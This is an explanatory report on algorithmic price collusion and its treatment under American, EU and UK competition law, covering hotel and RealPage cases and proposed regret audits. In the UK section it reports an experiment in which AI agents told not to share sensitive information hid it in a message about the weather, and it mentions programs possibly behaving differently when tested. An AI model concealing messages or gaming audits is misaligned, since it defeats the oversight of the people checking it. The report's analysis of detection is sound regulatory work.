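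The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its prices. The trial court found too few facts to support this, and on appeal the guests kept only their claim that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the western United States, rejected that claim on 15 August 2025.

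A licence is an agreement, but the guests had to show that it restrained competition for hotel rooms on the Strip. Bea found that it did not, because each hotel could ignore the recommendations, could use other software as well, and had the same reason to compete as before. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that several hotels hire to study their customers. If the research shows that guests like to sleep late, all the hotels may start charging for a later check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

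This comparison works well for software that serves each hotel separately, but it is less convincing for a program that prices rooms for several rivals at once. A research firm reports what guests want and leaves each hotel to decide what to charge, whereas a pricing program recommends a price. Its designer could make it recommend higher prices when nearby rivals also use it. Each hotel would still want to win guests, but the advice it followed would work against that aim.

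The guests did not allege that Cendyn's program worked this way, or even that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another hotel's rooms. Bea notes that the analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared such data among its customers.

Bea also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. This could matter for learning agents, because their owners may let them set prices without approval. But a firm that builds its own agent has no contract with an outside supplier for a court to examine, so two such firms would have a stronger defence than the Las Vegas hotels, which shared a supplier.

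In December 2025, the full Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the decision, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

### The Atlantic City hotels

Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels brought a similar case against the hotels and Cendyn. A trial court dismissed it in 2024, partly because it resembled the Las Vegas complaint. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal.

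The Atlantic City guests allege much more about confidential data. They say each hotel's system continuously sends its current, non-public prices and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker platform. The algorithm allegedly analyses this together with the same kind of data from competing hotels and produces new prices several times a day, which go straight into each hotel's booking system. Each hotel allegedly knew that its rivals also supplied such data, and that its rivals knew it did the same.

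The guests also allege that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. Cendyn allegedly told them to override a price only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it did so. A hotel that expects its rivals to follow the program has less reason to fear that they will undercut it. The Third Circuit concluded that this made a rim plausible. The court also gave weight to a former Cendyn vice president's advice that hotels avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition becomes fierce.

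Room prices provided further support. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell 8 percent while their room revenue rose about 22 percent. A casino-hotel with empty rooms has an extra reason to cut prices, because its guests also gamble. In the New Jersey regulator's 2017 report, casinos brought in about 72 percent of total revenue and rooms 11 percent. The court saw the hotels' failure to cut prices as a sign of collusion and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation".

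The hotels could also have raised prices without any agreement. If they had been charging too little for their rooms, better software would have raised prices and revenue while leaving more rooms empty. The Las Vegas guests had complained that the hotels switched from filling rooms to charging more for fewer of them, but Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm maximising its profit. The guests also allege that the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. American consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over those years, so inflation could explain much of the increase in room prices.

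The hotels argued that they could always override the software. The Third Circuit replied that, under an old rule, competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they don't always keep to the agreement. The hotels also noted that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. But the guests claim that the conspiracy lay in how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, not that it began when they bought it.

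The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would also break the law. The court answered that the guests had alleged more than the use of a common tool, because they said Rainmaker gathered confidential data from competitors and used it to recommend prices to all of them. It quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" would be allowed to collect every firm's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all how to price. She concluded that if Bob wouldn't be allowed to do this, an algorithm probably wouldn't be either.

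Two sellers with separate learning programs do not share an intermediary that collects confidential information from both and advises them on prices. Each program may learn to predict its rival's reaction, but only from public prices. The Third Circuit's reasoning therefore would not obviously apply to them, although that court takes a broader view than the Ninth Circuit of how software can help firms collude.

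### What pooled data proves

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, suggest that the Third and Ninth Circuit decisions may conflict and that the Supreme Court could step in. The conflict is smaller than the opposite results imply. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, because the guests had dropped that claim. The Third Circuit did decide that question for the Atlantic City hotels, but only on the assumption that their guests' allegations were true.

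A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* highlights the alleged pooling of confidential data, which is the clearest factual difference between the complaints. The acceptance rate can't explain the different outcomes, since both groups of guests cited the same figure of 90 percent.

Harrington doubts that sharing data with a supplier is good evidence of an agreement. A hotel might share its data even if none of its rivals did, because the supplier is better at analysing the data and can improve the hotel's prices. The hotel's rivals also could not work out its confidential data from the prices recommended to them, because the program's training is too complex.

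The Third Circuit takes the opposite view, that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from their sensitive data. Harrington explains why a hotel would let a supplier analyse its data, but not why it would want the supplier to use that data for a rival. A hotel might accept that in exchange for a better program. Evidence of what the hotels knew, and whether they could have kept their data separate, would help settle the question.

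Harrington argues that a software supplier could also be an unusually effective hub. It regularly receives its customers' actual prices, so it would notice if one of them cheated, and it could threaten to withdraw its service. But its conversations with customers are harder to use as evidence, because a pricing company is paid to discuss prices, whereas a manufacturer that keeps discussing retail prices with competing shops looks suspicious.

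### RealPage and apartment rents

The largest American dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in August 2024. In January 2025 they amended the complaint to add six large property managers, including Greystar, as defendants (*United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025).

RealPage estimates that it controls at least 80 percent of the American market for rent-pricing software. According to the complaint, landlords who use its two main programs send it data every night about each apartment, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the number of people who have visited or applied. RealPage combines these data to recommend rents to competing landlords. It told one landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

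The complaint also quotes people who seemed to see the software as a way to avoid competition. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used it, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". One landlord described another RealPage product, which used subscribers' confidential data to suggest rents, as "classic price fixing". Such remarks help a plaintiff show what the parties understood. Owners of separate learning programs would leave no such record unless they discussed what the programs were doing.

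The department alleged under Section 1 that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and, separately, that they had agreed to use the software to align their pricing. Neither claim requires the landlords to have met and chosen a rent. The department also objected to "guardrails" in the software, which overrode the model's normal results in ways that tended to raise rents. Under Section 2, it accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

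### What RealPage may do with landlords' data

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement sets different limits for training a model and for "runtime operation", its term for using the trained model to recommend a rent.

| Activity | Limit on non-public data |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | In general, only the property owner's own data |
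| Training a model | At least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Estimating local effects with current models | Nothing narrower than a whole state |
| Estimating local effects with future models trained on such data | Nothing narrower than the whole country |

RealPage may still use public data for its recommendations. If a property has less than two years of its own history and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may also use another owner's data. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for different owners in one area. It may make limited use of older market surveys but can't conduct new ones.

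Under the settlement, the software must also leave landlords free to reject a recommendation, and landlords must choose their own settings for accepting recommendations automatically. If the software limits how far a rent can fall, it must limit increases equally. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025). Gail Slater, who then led the department's antitrust work, defended the settlement, calling it "as good as any relief we would get", according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute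 asks how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules.

The institute's question points to the main gap in the settlement. Competing landlords can keep using the same model as long as RealPage limits the data that goes into it. This makes it harder for one landlord's confidential information to influence a competitor's rents, but in the experiments described earlier, programs reached high prices without such information.

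The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), but its summary calls the approval preliminary.

### The landlords and the states

Several landlords settled separately with the Justice Department. Under terms the Justice Department (2025) published in January 2025, Cortland must stop using RealPage's software and similar products or accept a compliance monitor. It must also keep certain sensitive data out of its own pricing software. Greystar's August 2025 settlement bars it from using software that relies on competitively sensitive data and from sharing such data with other landlords. LivCor accepted similar terms in December 2025.

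The decree the Justice Department (2026) proposed for Willow Bridge in July 2026 is stricter than RealPage's on one point. Willow Bridge can't use any third party's non-public data in its own software, even to train a model. RealPage may train on such data once the data are old enough.

The settlements have not ended the litigation. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court has allowed a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. The District of Columbia has reached further settlements in a parallel case. A court may therefore still have to decide whether the arrangement the Justice Department challenged was illegal.

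The following table compares the three disputes with the case of two sellers whose programs learn separately.

| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* | RealPage | Separate learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of rivals' non-public data | Not alleged | Alleged | Alleged | No |
| Agreement involving rivals | Claim dropped on appeal | Plausible, according to the court | Alleged | None |
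| Outcome | Hotels won | Case continues | Settled with the Justice Department | Probably lawful |

### Higher rents and better forecasts

Harrington cites research by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim as evidence that rents exceeded the competitive level. Their study of American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times than other buildings in the same market. Better forecasting would produce this pattern, which can help tenants when demand is weak. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, including in buildings that did not use it.

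Higher rents in buildings that don't use the software can arise without an agreement between landlords. A landlord whose neighbours charge more can usually raise its own rents and lose few tenants. Landlords may also have adopted the software most widely in cities where rents were rising for other reasons. The evidence is therefore more useful for showing that wide adoption may harm tenants than for proving an agreement.

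Pricing software can also improve forecasts and coordinate prices at the same time. Harrington describes models in which a supplier designs its program to maximise its customers' joint profit. Suppose better forecasts are worth $30 a month per apartment to a landlord, and the supplier has added a markup to every customer's recommended rent. A landlord that dropped the software and undercut its neighbours might gain $20 a month from extra tenants but would lose the $30, so it keeps the software and accepts the markup. If the forecasts were worth only $10, it would drop the software. More useful software can sustain a larger markup, so a benefit to landlords doesn't rule out collusion.

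RealPage told prospective customers that competitors' data would help them outperform rival properties by 2 to 7 percent. Landlords in the same area can't all outperform one another, so if they all gain from the same software, the money must come from lower costs, fuller buildings or higher rents.

### The Justice Department's advice to companies

The Justice Department still judges algorithmic pricing by whether there was an agreement. In September 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, advised companies to check what data their pricing tools use, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information or feed it back into pricing decisions. Morrison Foerster reports that Glad welcomed the Third Circuit's use of familiar principles but did not overstate the significance of its decision. That case is civil and at an early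 stage, whereas in a criminal case the government must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

Glad also urged companies to report possible violations before they have finished investigating them. A pricing tool may involve engineers, salespeople and an outside supplier, none of whom sees everything, so many people may be able to report a problem.

A company whose own program uses only public prices could give reassuring answers to all of Glad's questions, even if the program had learned to punish a rival's price cuts. Its engineers might not know about this behavior and so could not report it.

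### State and city laws

California and New York have passed laws aimed specifically at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more persons use and that draw on competitor data to influence prices. The law bans their use as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes such a method from coercing others to adopt its recommendations. Software that relies on public prices can qualify, because the law's definition isn't limited to confidential data.

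The California law also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust act, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. They must still allege a conspiracy or coercion, so alleging only high prices and shared software is not enough.

New York's law applies only to housing and has an effective date of 15 December 2025. It forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations that software bases on data collected from several landlords. A plaintiff therefore doesn't have to prove a separate agreement among the landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. Several cities have passed their own restrictions on rental software, beginning with San Francisco in 2024.

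Two sellers that each build their own learning program would probably fall outside the California law, because neither program has two users. If they rented the same program and it used each seller's public prices to set the other's, the program could meet the law's definition, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. New York's law targets software that gathers data from several landlords. It would not apply to sellers in other markets, and its application to a landlord's own program could depend on whether copying rivals' advertised rents counts as collecting data from them.

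## European and British law on coordination by algorithm

European competition law also lets a firm watch its rivals and charge a high price. But unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers some coordination that falls short of an agreement, because it bans both agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice requires some form of contact or common understanding between the firms, so two sellers whose programs separately learned to keep prices high would probably still escape the ban.

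### What makes a practice concerted

Firms make an agreement under Article 101 when they express a shared will to cooperate. They engage in a concerted practice when they stop short of an agreement but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition", in the words of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

To prove a concerted practice, an authority must show that competitors coordinated with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that the coordination influenced what they did. EU law presumes this influence if the firms stay active on the market after exchanging information. For example, if a hotel manager tells a rival that her rooms will cost more in June, the authority doesn't have to prove that the rival would otherwise have charged less that month.

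The harder question is usually whether the firms concerted at all. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, holds that each firm must decide its policy independently. Firms therefore may not have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans, if the aim or effect is to distort normal competition.

A firm can respond to its rivals' prices and still act independently. Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) describes lawful responses as "intelligent adaptation", which resembles the conscious parallelism that American law permits. It adds that the line between adaptation and infringement remains uncertain even for human pricing.

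### The Lithuanian discount cap

The leading European case on coordination through software concerns E-TURAS, an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies licensed from the company Eturas. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment.

On 25 August 2009, Eturas's director emailed at least one agency and asked it to vote on reducing online discounts from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator told at least two agencies through its internal mail that from 2 pm the system would reduce any discount above 3 percent to that level. The administrator wrote that the cap would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still offer more than 3 percent, but only by taking extra technical steps.

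The Lithuanian competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law. It imposed fines totalling 5 million litas (about €1.4 million) but spared the agency that had reported the practice. In the authority's view, each agency that used the system without objecting could assume that its competitors would also limit their discounts, so the platform served the same purpose as the meetings of an ordinary cartel. The agencies argued that they weren't liable for something Eturas had done by itself, and several said they had never read the message.

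Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether an agency's silence was enough to make it liable. The Court of Justice ruled on 21 January 2016 that a court may presume an agency took part if the agency knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself. But the presumption of innocence prevents a court from treating the sending of a message as proof that an agency read it. A national court may infer knowledge if other consistent evidence supports it, as long as the agency has a realistic chance to show otherwise, for example by proving that it hadn't opened that part of the system.

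An agency that didn't know about the message was not liable merely because the software capped its discounts. Liability required other evidence that the agency had tacitly consented.

An agency that knew about the plan could avoid liability by objecting clearly to Eturas or reporting the matter to the authorities. It didn't have to write to every competitor, because it couldn't know who had received the message. It could also avoid liability by showing that it had systematically given discounts above 3 percent. The Lithuanian court applied these rules to the individual agencies later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017).

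### Posters on Amazon's British marketplace

In a British case from the same year, Trod and GB eye, which sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK site, had agreed not to undercut each other, so nobody had to infer what they knew. They then set their repricing software to undercut every rival except one another.

The software sometimes failed, and the sellers' employees complained by email. One wrote, "Presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list", according to a legal alert on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, issued its decision in August 2016. According to another Mondaq article, Trod paid a fine of £163,371, while GB eye received immunity for reporting the cartel.

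The poster case was legally simple because the sellers made their agreement before they used software to carry it out. The case would have been much harder without the emails, because the prices alone would have shown only two sellers that undercut everyone but each other. Two programs that had learned to avoid a price war could produce a similar pattern.

### A firm's responsibility for its software

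Under the Commission's guidelines, a pricing practice that is illegal offline is probably illegal online too, and a firm can't avoid liability by pointing out that an algorithm set its prices. The Commission compares the algorithm to an employee or outside consultant who works under the firm's "direction or control".

Comparing a pricing program to an employee settles who is responsible for the program's conduct, but not whether that conduct is illegal. If an employee may lawfully keep a price high because she expects a rival to retaliate against a cut, the same reasoning suggests that a program may too. The Commission accepts that firms can independently use algorithms to monitor competitors' prices and inform their own.

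The Commission is much stricter about shared tools. A firm is likely to infringe Article 101 if it enters a pricing rule, such as undercutting a particular rival by 5 percent, in a tool that its competitors also use. This applies even without an explicit agreement on future prices, because the rule reveals to competitors how the firm will behave. Competitors may also be colluding if they feed commercially sensitive data into one supplier's program, but using public data is legal.

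A firm that supplies data to a software company is liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the company would pass the data to competitors and accepted that risk. A firm that receives a rival's data is liable if it knew of the anticompetitive aim and intended to contribute to it.

Software can also spread the effects of an illegal restriction to firms that took no part in it. In 2018 the Commission fined Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of €111 million for preventing online shops from setting their own retail prices. The manufacturers used monitoring software to find shops that charged too little, then threatened or penalised them. Many retailers used programs that automatically matched competitors' prices, so forcing one shop to charge more could raise prices at others.

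### Open investigations

In July 2025 Linsey McCallum, then deputy head of the Commission's competition department, said that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way, according to a third article on Mondaq. In March 2026 she said that the Commission was also reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale to find suspicious behaviour. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the EU has not yet issued an infringement decision in this area. A cartel investigation starts from a suspected agreement or concerted practice, so these cases are unlikely to concern programs that learned separately.

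The national cases with public details mostly involve shared data:

- In Britain, the CMA opened an investigation in February 2026 into leading hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a data company. The law firm TLT identifies the company as CoStar, which is also under investigation.
- In Poland, the competition authority suspects banks of coordinating the price of loans with algorithms that use the country's largest credit risk database and the banks' own non-public information. It is also investigating whether three drug wholesalers, with 80 percent of the market between them, exchanged sensitive data through IT systems.

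Dutch officials have gone further by including the risk of tacit coordination between airlines' algorithms in a study of airline pricing, which began in July 2025. The study did not start from a suspected infringement. An Italian inquiry into air fares to Sicily and Sardinia ended in July 2025 without enforcement proceedings. Harrington mentions investigations of fuel pricing outside Europe, in Brazil and Canada.

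### What the British regulator expects

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban on agreements and concerted practices, the Chapter I prohibition. In the CMA's *AI and collusion* (4 March 2026), Karen Croxson and Juliette Enser describe four ways algorithms might raise prices, which they take from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

| Risk | How it works | Legal position, according to the CMA |
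|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cartel | Rivals agree, then use software to apply and police the agreement | Clearly illegal |
| Hub and spoke | Rivals exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data hub | Can be illegal without an explicit agreement |
| Predictable agent | Programs follow a price leader and punish price cuts | Covered only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
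| Autonomous AI | Programs told to maximise profit learn to coordinate | No position stated |

In a market investigation, the CMA can also remedy problems caused by coordination without proving an infringement or establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. It can, for example, order a company to sell part of its business. Croxson and Enser mention this power when they discuss predictable agents, but the reasoning would apply equally to programs that learned to coordinate by themselves.

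Five days later, the CMA published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which warns of "agentic collusion", where interaction between autonomous agents acting for different businesses could weaken competition. Like the Commission, the CMA considers businesses responsible for the results of pricing decisions that AI systems shape.

Croxson and Enser also discuss agents that hide messages to each other. They cite an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Pricing agents that did this would go beyond tacit collusion, because one firm's agent would be passing information to another's. The firms might not know about it, and no court has yet decided whether an agent's secret message counts as contact between them.

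The CMA says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not as a replacement for legal and economic analysis. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover.

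The CMA's main advice to firms is not to share confidential data with competitors, even through a software supplier, and to make sure that competitors' confidential data doesn't influence their own prices. A firm that trains its own program on public prices would meet both conditions.

Other parts of the advice are more relevant to such a firm. The CMA suggests auditing algorithms where necessary, testing how language models respond to different prompts, and adding explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions had mixed results in the experiments with language models.

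Liability can depend on what a firm knows, and Van Bael & Bellis observe that customers of a shared pricing tool might reduce their legal risk by knowing less about how it works and who else uses it. At a June 2026 panel summarised in the Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude* (2026), Eve Meurgey of the CMA argued that firms should know how their algorithms work because they may be breaking the law "whether they actively intend to or not". She also mentioned a government proposal to let the CMA test companies' AI systems under specified conditions in competition cases, which would make the CMA less dependent on what the companies know or disclose.

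### Two sellers with separately trained programs

Suppose two shops each train a program on public prices and their own sales. As in the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the programs settle on a price of 1.78, which is more than buyers would pay under competition, and respond to price cuts with a short price war. Each shop is responsible for the prices its program sets.

There is no concertation, because neither shop has told the other anything, directly or through a supplier, and each has used only public information. There is therefore no causal link to establish between concertation and the shops' prices.

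An authority could try to infer secret contact between firms from their prices. The Court of Justice accepts indirect evidence, but usually only if there is no other plausible explanation for it. The experiments provide another explanation, tacit collusion by software, because the programs in them did not communicate. Research that makes this explanation more credible may therefore help defendants.

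The Commission accepts that petrol stations display their current prices, because this helps drivers compare them, even though competitors can see them too. It is more suspicious of public announcements about future intentions, which don't commit the firm to its customers but may reveal its plans to competitors. Most prices in the experiments are like those on the petrol station's sign, because buyers can act on them. A program that briefly raised its price at night, when almost nobody was shopping, to invite a rival to follow would be closer to an announcement. The Commission has not explained how it would distinguish such signals from ordinary prices when algorithms set them.

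If an engineer at one shop discovers what the program has learned and the manager keeps it running, the manager's knowledge probably doesn't make this illegal, although none of the European cases discussed here decides the point. The definition of a concerted practice does seem to fit, since the manager knowingly benefits from cooperation that replaces the risks of competition. But knowledge mattered in *Eturas* because the agencies had received a common plan and their silence could count as accepting it, whereas nobody has proposed anything to this manager. A manager who set prices by hand could also lawfully keep them high because she expected a competitor to retaliate.

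The answer would change if the two managers met and agreed to leave their programs on. It could also change if one manager told the other, or announced publicly, that their program would keep prices high as long as the competitor's did. The answer is less clear if both managers learned about the effect from a newspaper and each realised that the other had read it too. An authority might argue that both had then tacitly consented, but the newspaper article would have contained no request for them to consent to.

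It is also unclear how such a manager could distance herself. The Lithuanian agencies could object to Eturas or offer a bigger discount than the cap allowed. An independent seller has no administrator to write to, so she could only switch off the program or instruct it to charge less. The law would then require her to give up a profit she could lawfully have earned by making the same decisions herself.

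### Whether the law has a gap

The legal alert that includes the poster sellers' emails takes the view that Article 101 does not cover programs that arrive at high prices independently. It calls this the "classic oligopoly problem in digital form", because the law has never had a good way to deal with a few large firms that keep prices high merely by watching each other. An article from Chambers, a legal directory, also says such cases will probably be hard to prosecute without evidence of an agreement.

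Others see no need for major reform. At the June 2026 panel, Nissim Massarano of the law firm Clifford Chance argued that existing law is broadly sufficient, particularly for deciding when a "common understanding" becomes collusion. He also opposed holding firms liable simply because they benefit from an AI model. The economist Gytautas Karklius of the consultancy Compass Lexecon said that algorithms make cases more complex but don't change the underlying economics of tacit collusion. He expects human oversight, changes in the market and differences between algorithms to make coordination less likely in practice.

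The two sides disagree mainly about whether the law should cover more than it does. If separately trained programs rarely collude outside simulations, extending the ban could punish ordinary competition to solve a minor problem. If they often do, Karklius's point that the economics are unchanged is not very reassuring, because tacit collusion between people is limited partly by the difficulty of coordinating without talking. Programs that learn to coordinate would weaken that limit without making anyone's conduct illegal. In Britain, a market investigation could still address the resulting prices, but Article 101 gives the Commission no comparable power.

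## Proposed tests and limits for pricing algorithms

Two firms whose programs separately learn to keep prices high probably break neither American nor European competition law. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, quote a judge's explanation of why courts tolerate the same conduct among people. In 1988 Judge Breyer wrote that such pricing is undesirable, but that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Software may weaken this practical objection, because officials can test a program in ways that they can't test a manager. The main proposals differ in what someone would examine:

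| Proposal | What someone examines | Who holds the data | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain programs | Source code, or responses to test inputs | Seller or its supplier | A prohibited property, such as punishing price cuts |
| Regret audit | A log of prices, sales and price probabilities | Seller | Other prices would clearly have earned more |
| Limits on inputs | The data a program receives | Seller or its supplier | Use of prohibited data |
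| Steering buyers | Current and past prices | Marketplace | No violation, but expensive sellers lose buyers |
| Audit of shared software | Recommended prices at different levels of adoption | Supplier | Prices rise as more rivals adopt |

### Banning programs that punish price cuts

In 2018 Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing programs with certain properties. The obvious property to prohibit is a reward-punishment scheme. To check for such properties, officials could read a program's source code or run the program on simulated market data and watch its prices.

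Hartline and colleagues point out that reading a pricing algorithm's code requires expensive experts and may expose trade secrets. It also reveals little about a neural network, or about a Q-learning program that has not yet learned its strategy.

Running the program is more promising, as the forced price cuts in the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues showed. But a regulator would need to define punishment precisely, since competitive sellers also respond to price cuts. The colluding programs charged about 1.54 whether the rival cut its price slightly, to 1.74, or deeply, to 1.43. A competitive seller that cared only about the current period would charge 1.59 in the first case and 1.46 in the second. The colluding program therefore reacted more harshly than a competitive one to the slight cut but more mildly to the deep cut, so in the second case a ban on large price reductions would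 catch the competitive program instead.

Officials also can't try every input. A program that tracks ten rivals, each with 100 possible prices, can face 10²⁰ combinations. Its designer might make it behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A seller could also pass the test honestly and still charge high prices, because some programs reach high prices without punishing rivals.

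*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines whether a program's responses alone can reveal collusion to an authority that doesn't know demand, the competitive price or how the firm trained the program. The paper notes that how much information the authority can access is itself a regulatory choice, and that more access improves detection but reduces firms' confidentiality.

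### Estimating the profit a seller passed up

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs neither the source code nor any data from rivals. A competitive seller charges the most profitable price given what its rivals are doing, while a colluding seller passes up the immediate profit from undercutting them. The auditor estimates this missed profit as swap regret, the gain from replacing every use of one price with some other price.

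The seller's program must record each price it charges, the resulting sales, and the probability it assigned to each possible price. In a hypothetical example, a product costs the seller $10, and one potential buyer arrives each round.

| Price | Share of rounds | Share of visitors who buy | Average profit per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 10% | 70% | $2.80 |
| $17 | 10% | 55% | $3.85 |
| $20 | 80% | 30% | $3.00 |

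The auditor first estimates how many sales the program would have made at each price if it had charged that price in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the program charges $17 about 1,000 times and makes 550 sales at that price. The auditor divides those sales by the 10 percent probability of charging $17, which gives 5,500 sales, or 55 percent of all visitors. This works because the program chose its price at random, so the visitors who saw $17 were no different on average from the others.

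Next, the auditor finds the best replacement for each price. Charging $17 instead of $20 would earn 85 cents more in 80 percent of rounds, or 68 cents per round on average. Charging $17 instead of $14 would earn $1.05 more in 10 percent of rounds, or about 10 cents per round. The seller's regret is therefore about 79 cents per visitor.

If the auditor knows only a range of possible costs, the auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in the range and uses the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the level of regret the regulator will accept. If r is 20 cents, the limit is 40 cents, and a seller known to have a cost of $10 fails.

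### How much data the audit needs

The audit is reliable once the number of rounds reaches

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted probability of error, and π is the lowest probability the program gives to any price. With this much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with at least the same probability. Sellers in between may pass or fail.

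In the example, with α at 5 percent, the formula requires about 128 million visitors. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need 351 years to collect this data, while a product page with a million visitors a day would need about four months. The formula gives an amount that is always sufficient, so less may be enough in practice. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the requirement is large and that the method suits online markets with frequent transactions.

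A program that doesn't experiment enough for the audit can set some prices at random. If the program in the example would otherwise always charge $20, choosing at random in 30 percent of rounds would produce the shares in the table. Choosing at random in only 3 percent of rounds would cost the seller less profit, but the audit would then need 84 times as much data.

The 2025 version of the audit no longer requires a program to try every price. The auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the nearest lower price the program tried. If the seller had never charged $17, the auditor would assume that 70 percent of visitors would have bought at that price, which would increase the estimated regret. If the program has tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every visitor would have bought. A seller therefore can't pass just by never testing lower prices.

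### What the audit can and can't detect

An auditor would detect high prices that depend on punishment, because the regret calculation ignores how rivals would react to a price cut. An auditor would also detect sellers that price too high because they have misjudged demand. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline's 2026 survey, prices become competitive if every seller's swap regret approaches zero. This definition lets sellers respond to shared information. For example, two hotels may both charge more on weekdays because they know that business travellers are in town.

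If only one seller has low swap regret, prices can stay high, as they do when an optimising seller exploits a learner. The learner would pass the audit, but Hartline and colleagues expect the optimiser to fail it.

An audit of ordinary regret would be too lenient. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 can recognise buyers who place a low value on both sellers' products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would earn more than this combination, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But if it charged 0.60 instead of 0.66, its profit from the other buyers would rise from about 0.158 to 0.171. Swap regret includes this missed profit because it measures the gain from replacing each price separately.

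Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness. In the three-price example, the seller's regret falls from 79 cents to 16 cents if the regulator considers a cost of $13.40 plausible. With 128 million rounds, the error margin adds 20 cents, and the seller passes with a total of 36 cents.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with two Q-learning programs setting prices for sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. A regulator with a regret limit of 0.006 would catch this seller only if it could rule out the higher cost. The researchers suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. Suppliers of pricing software could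 also be required to record the costs their customers enter.

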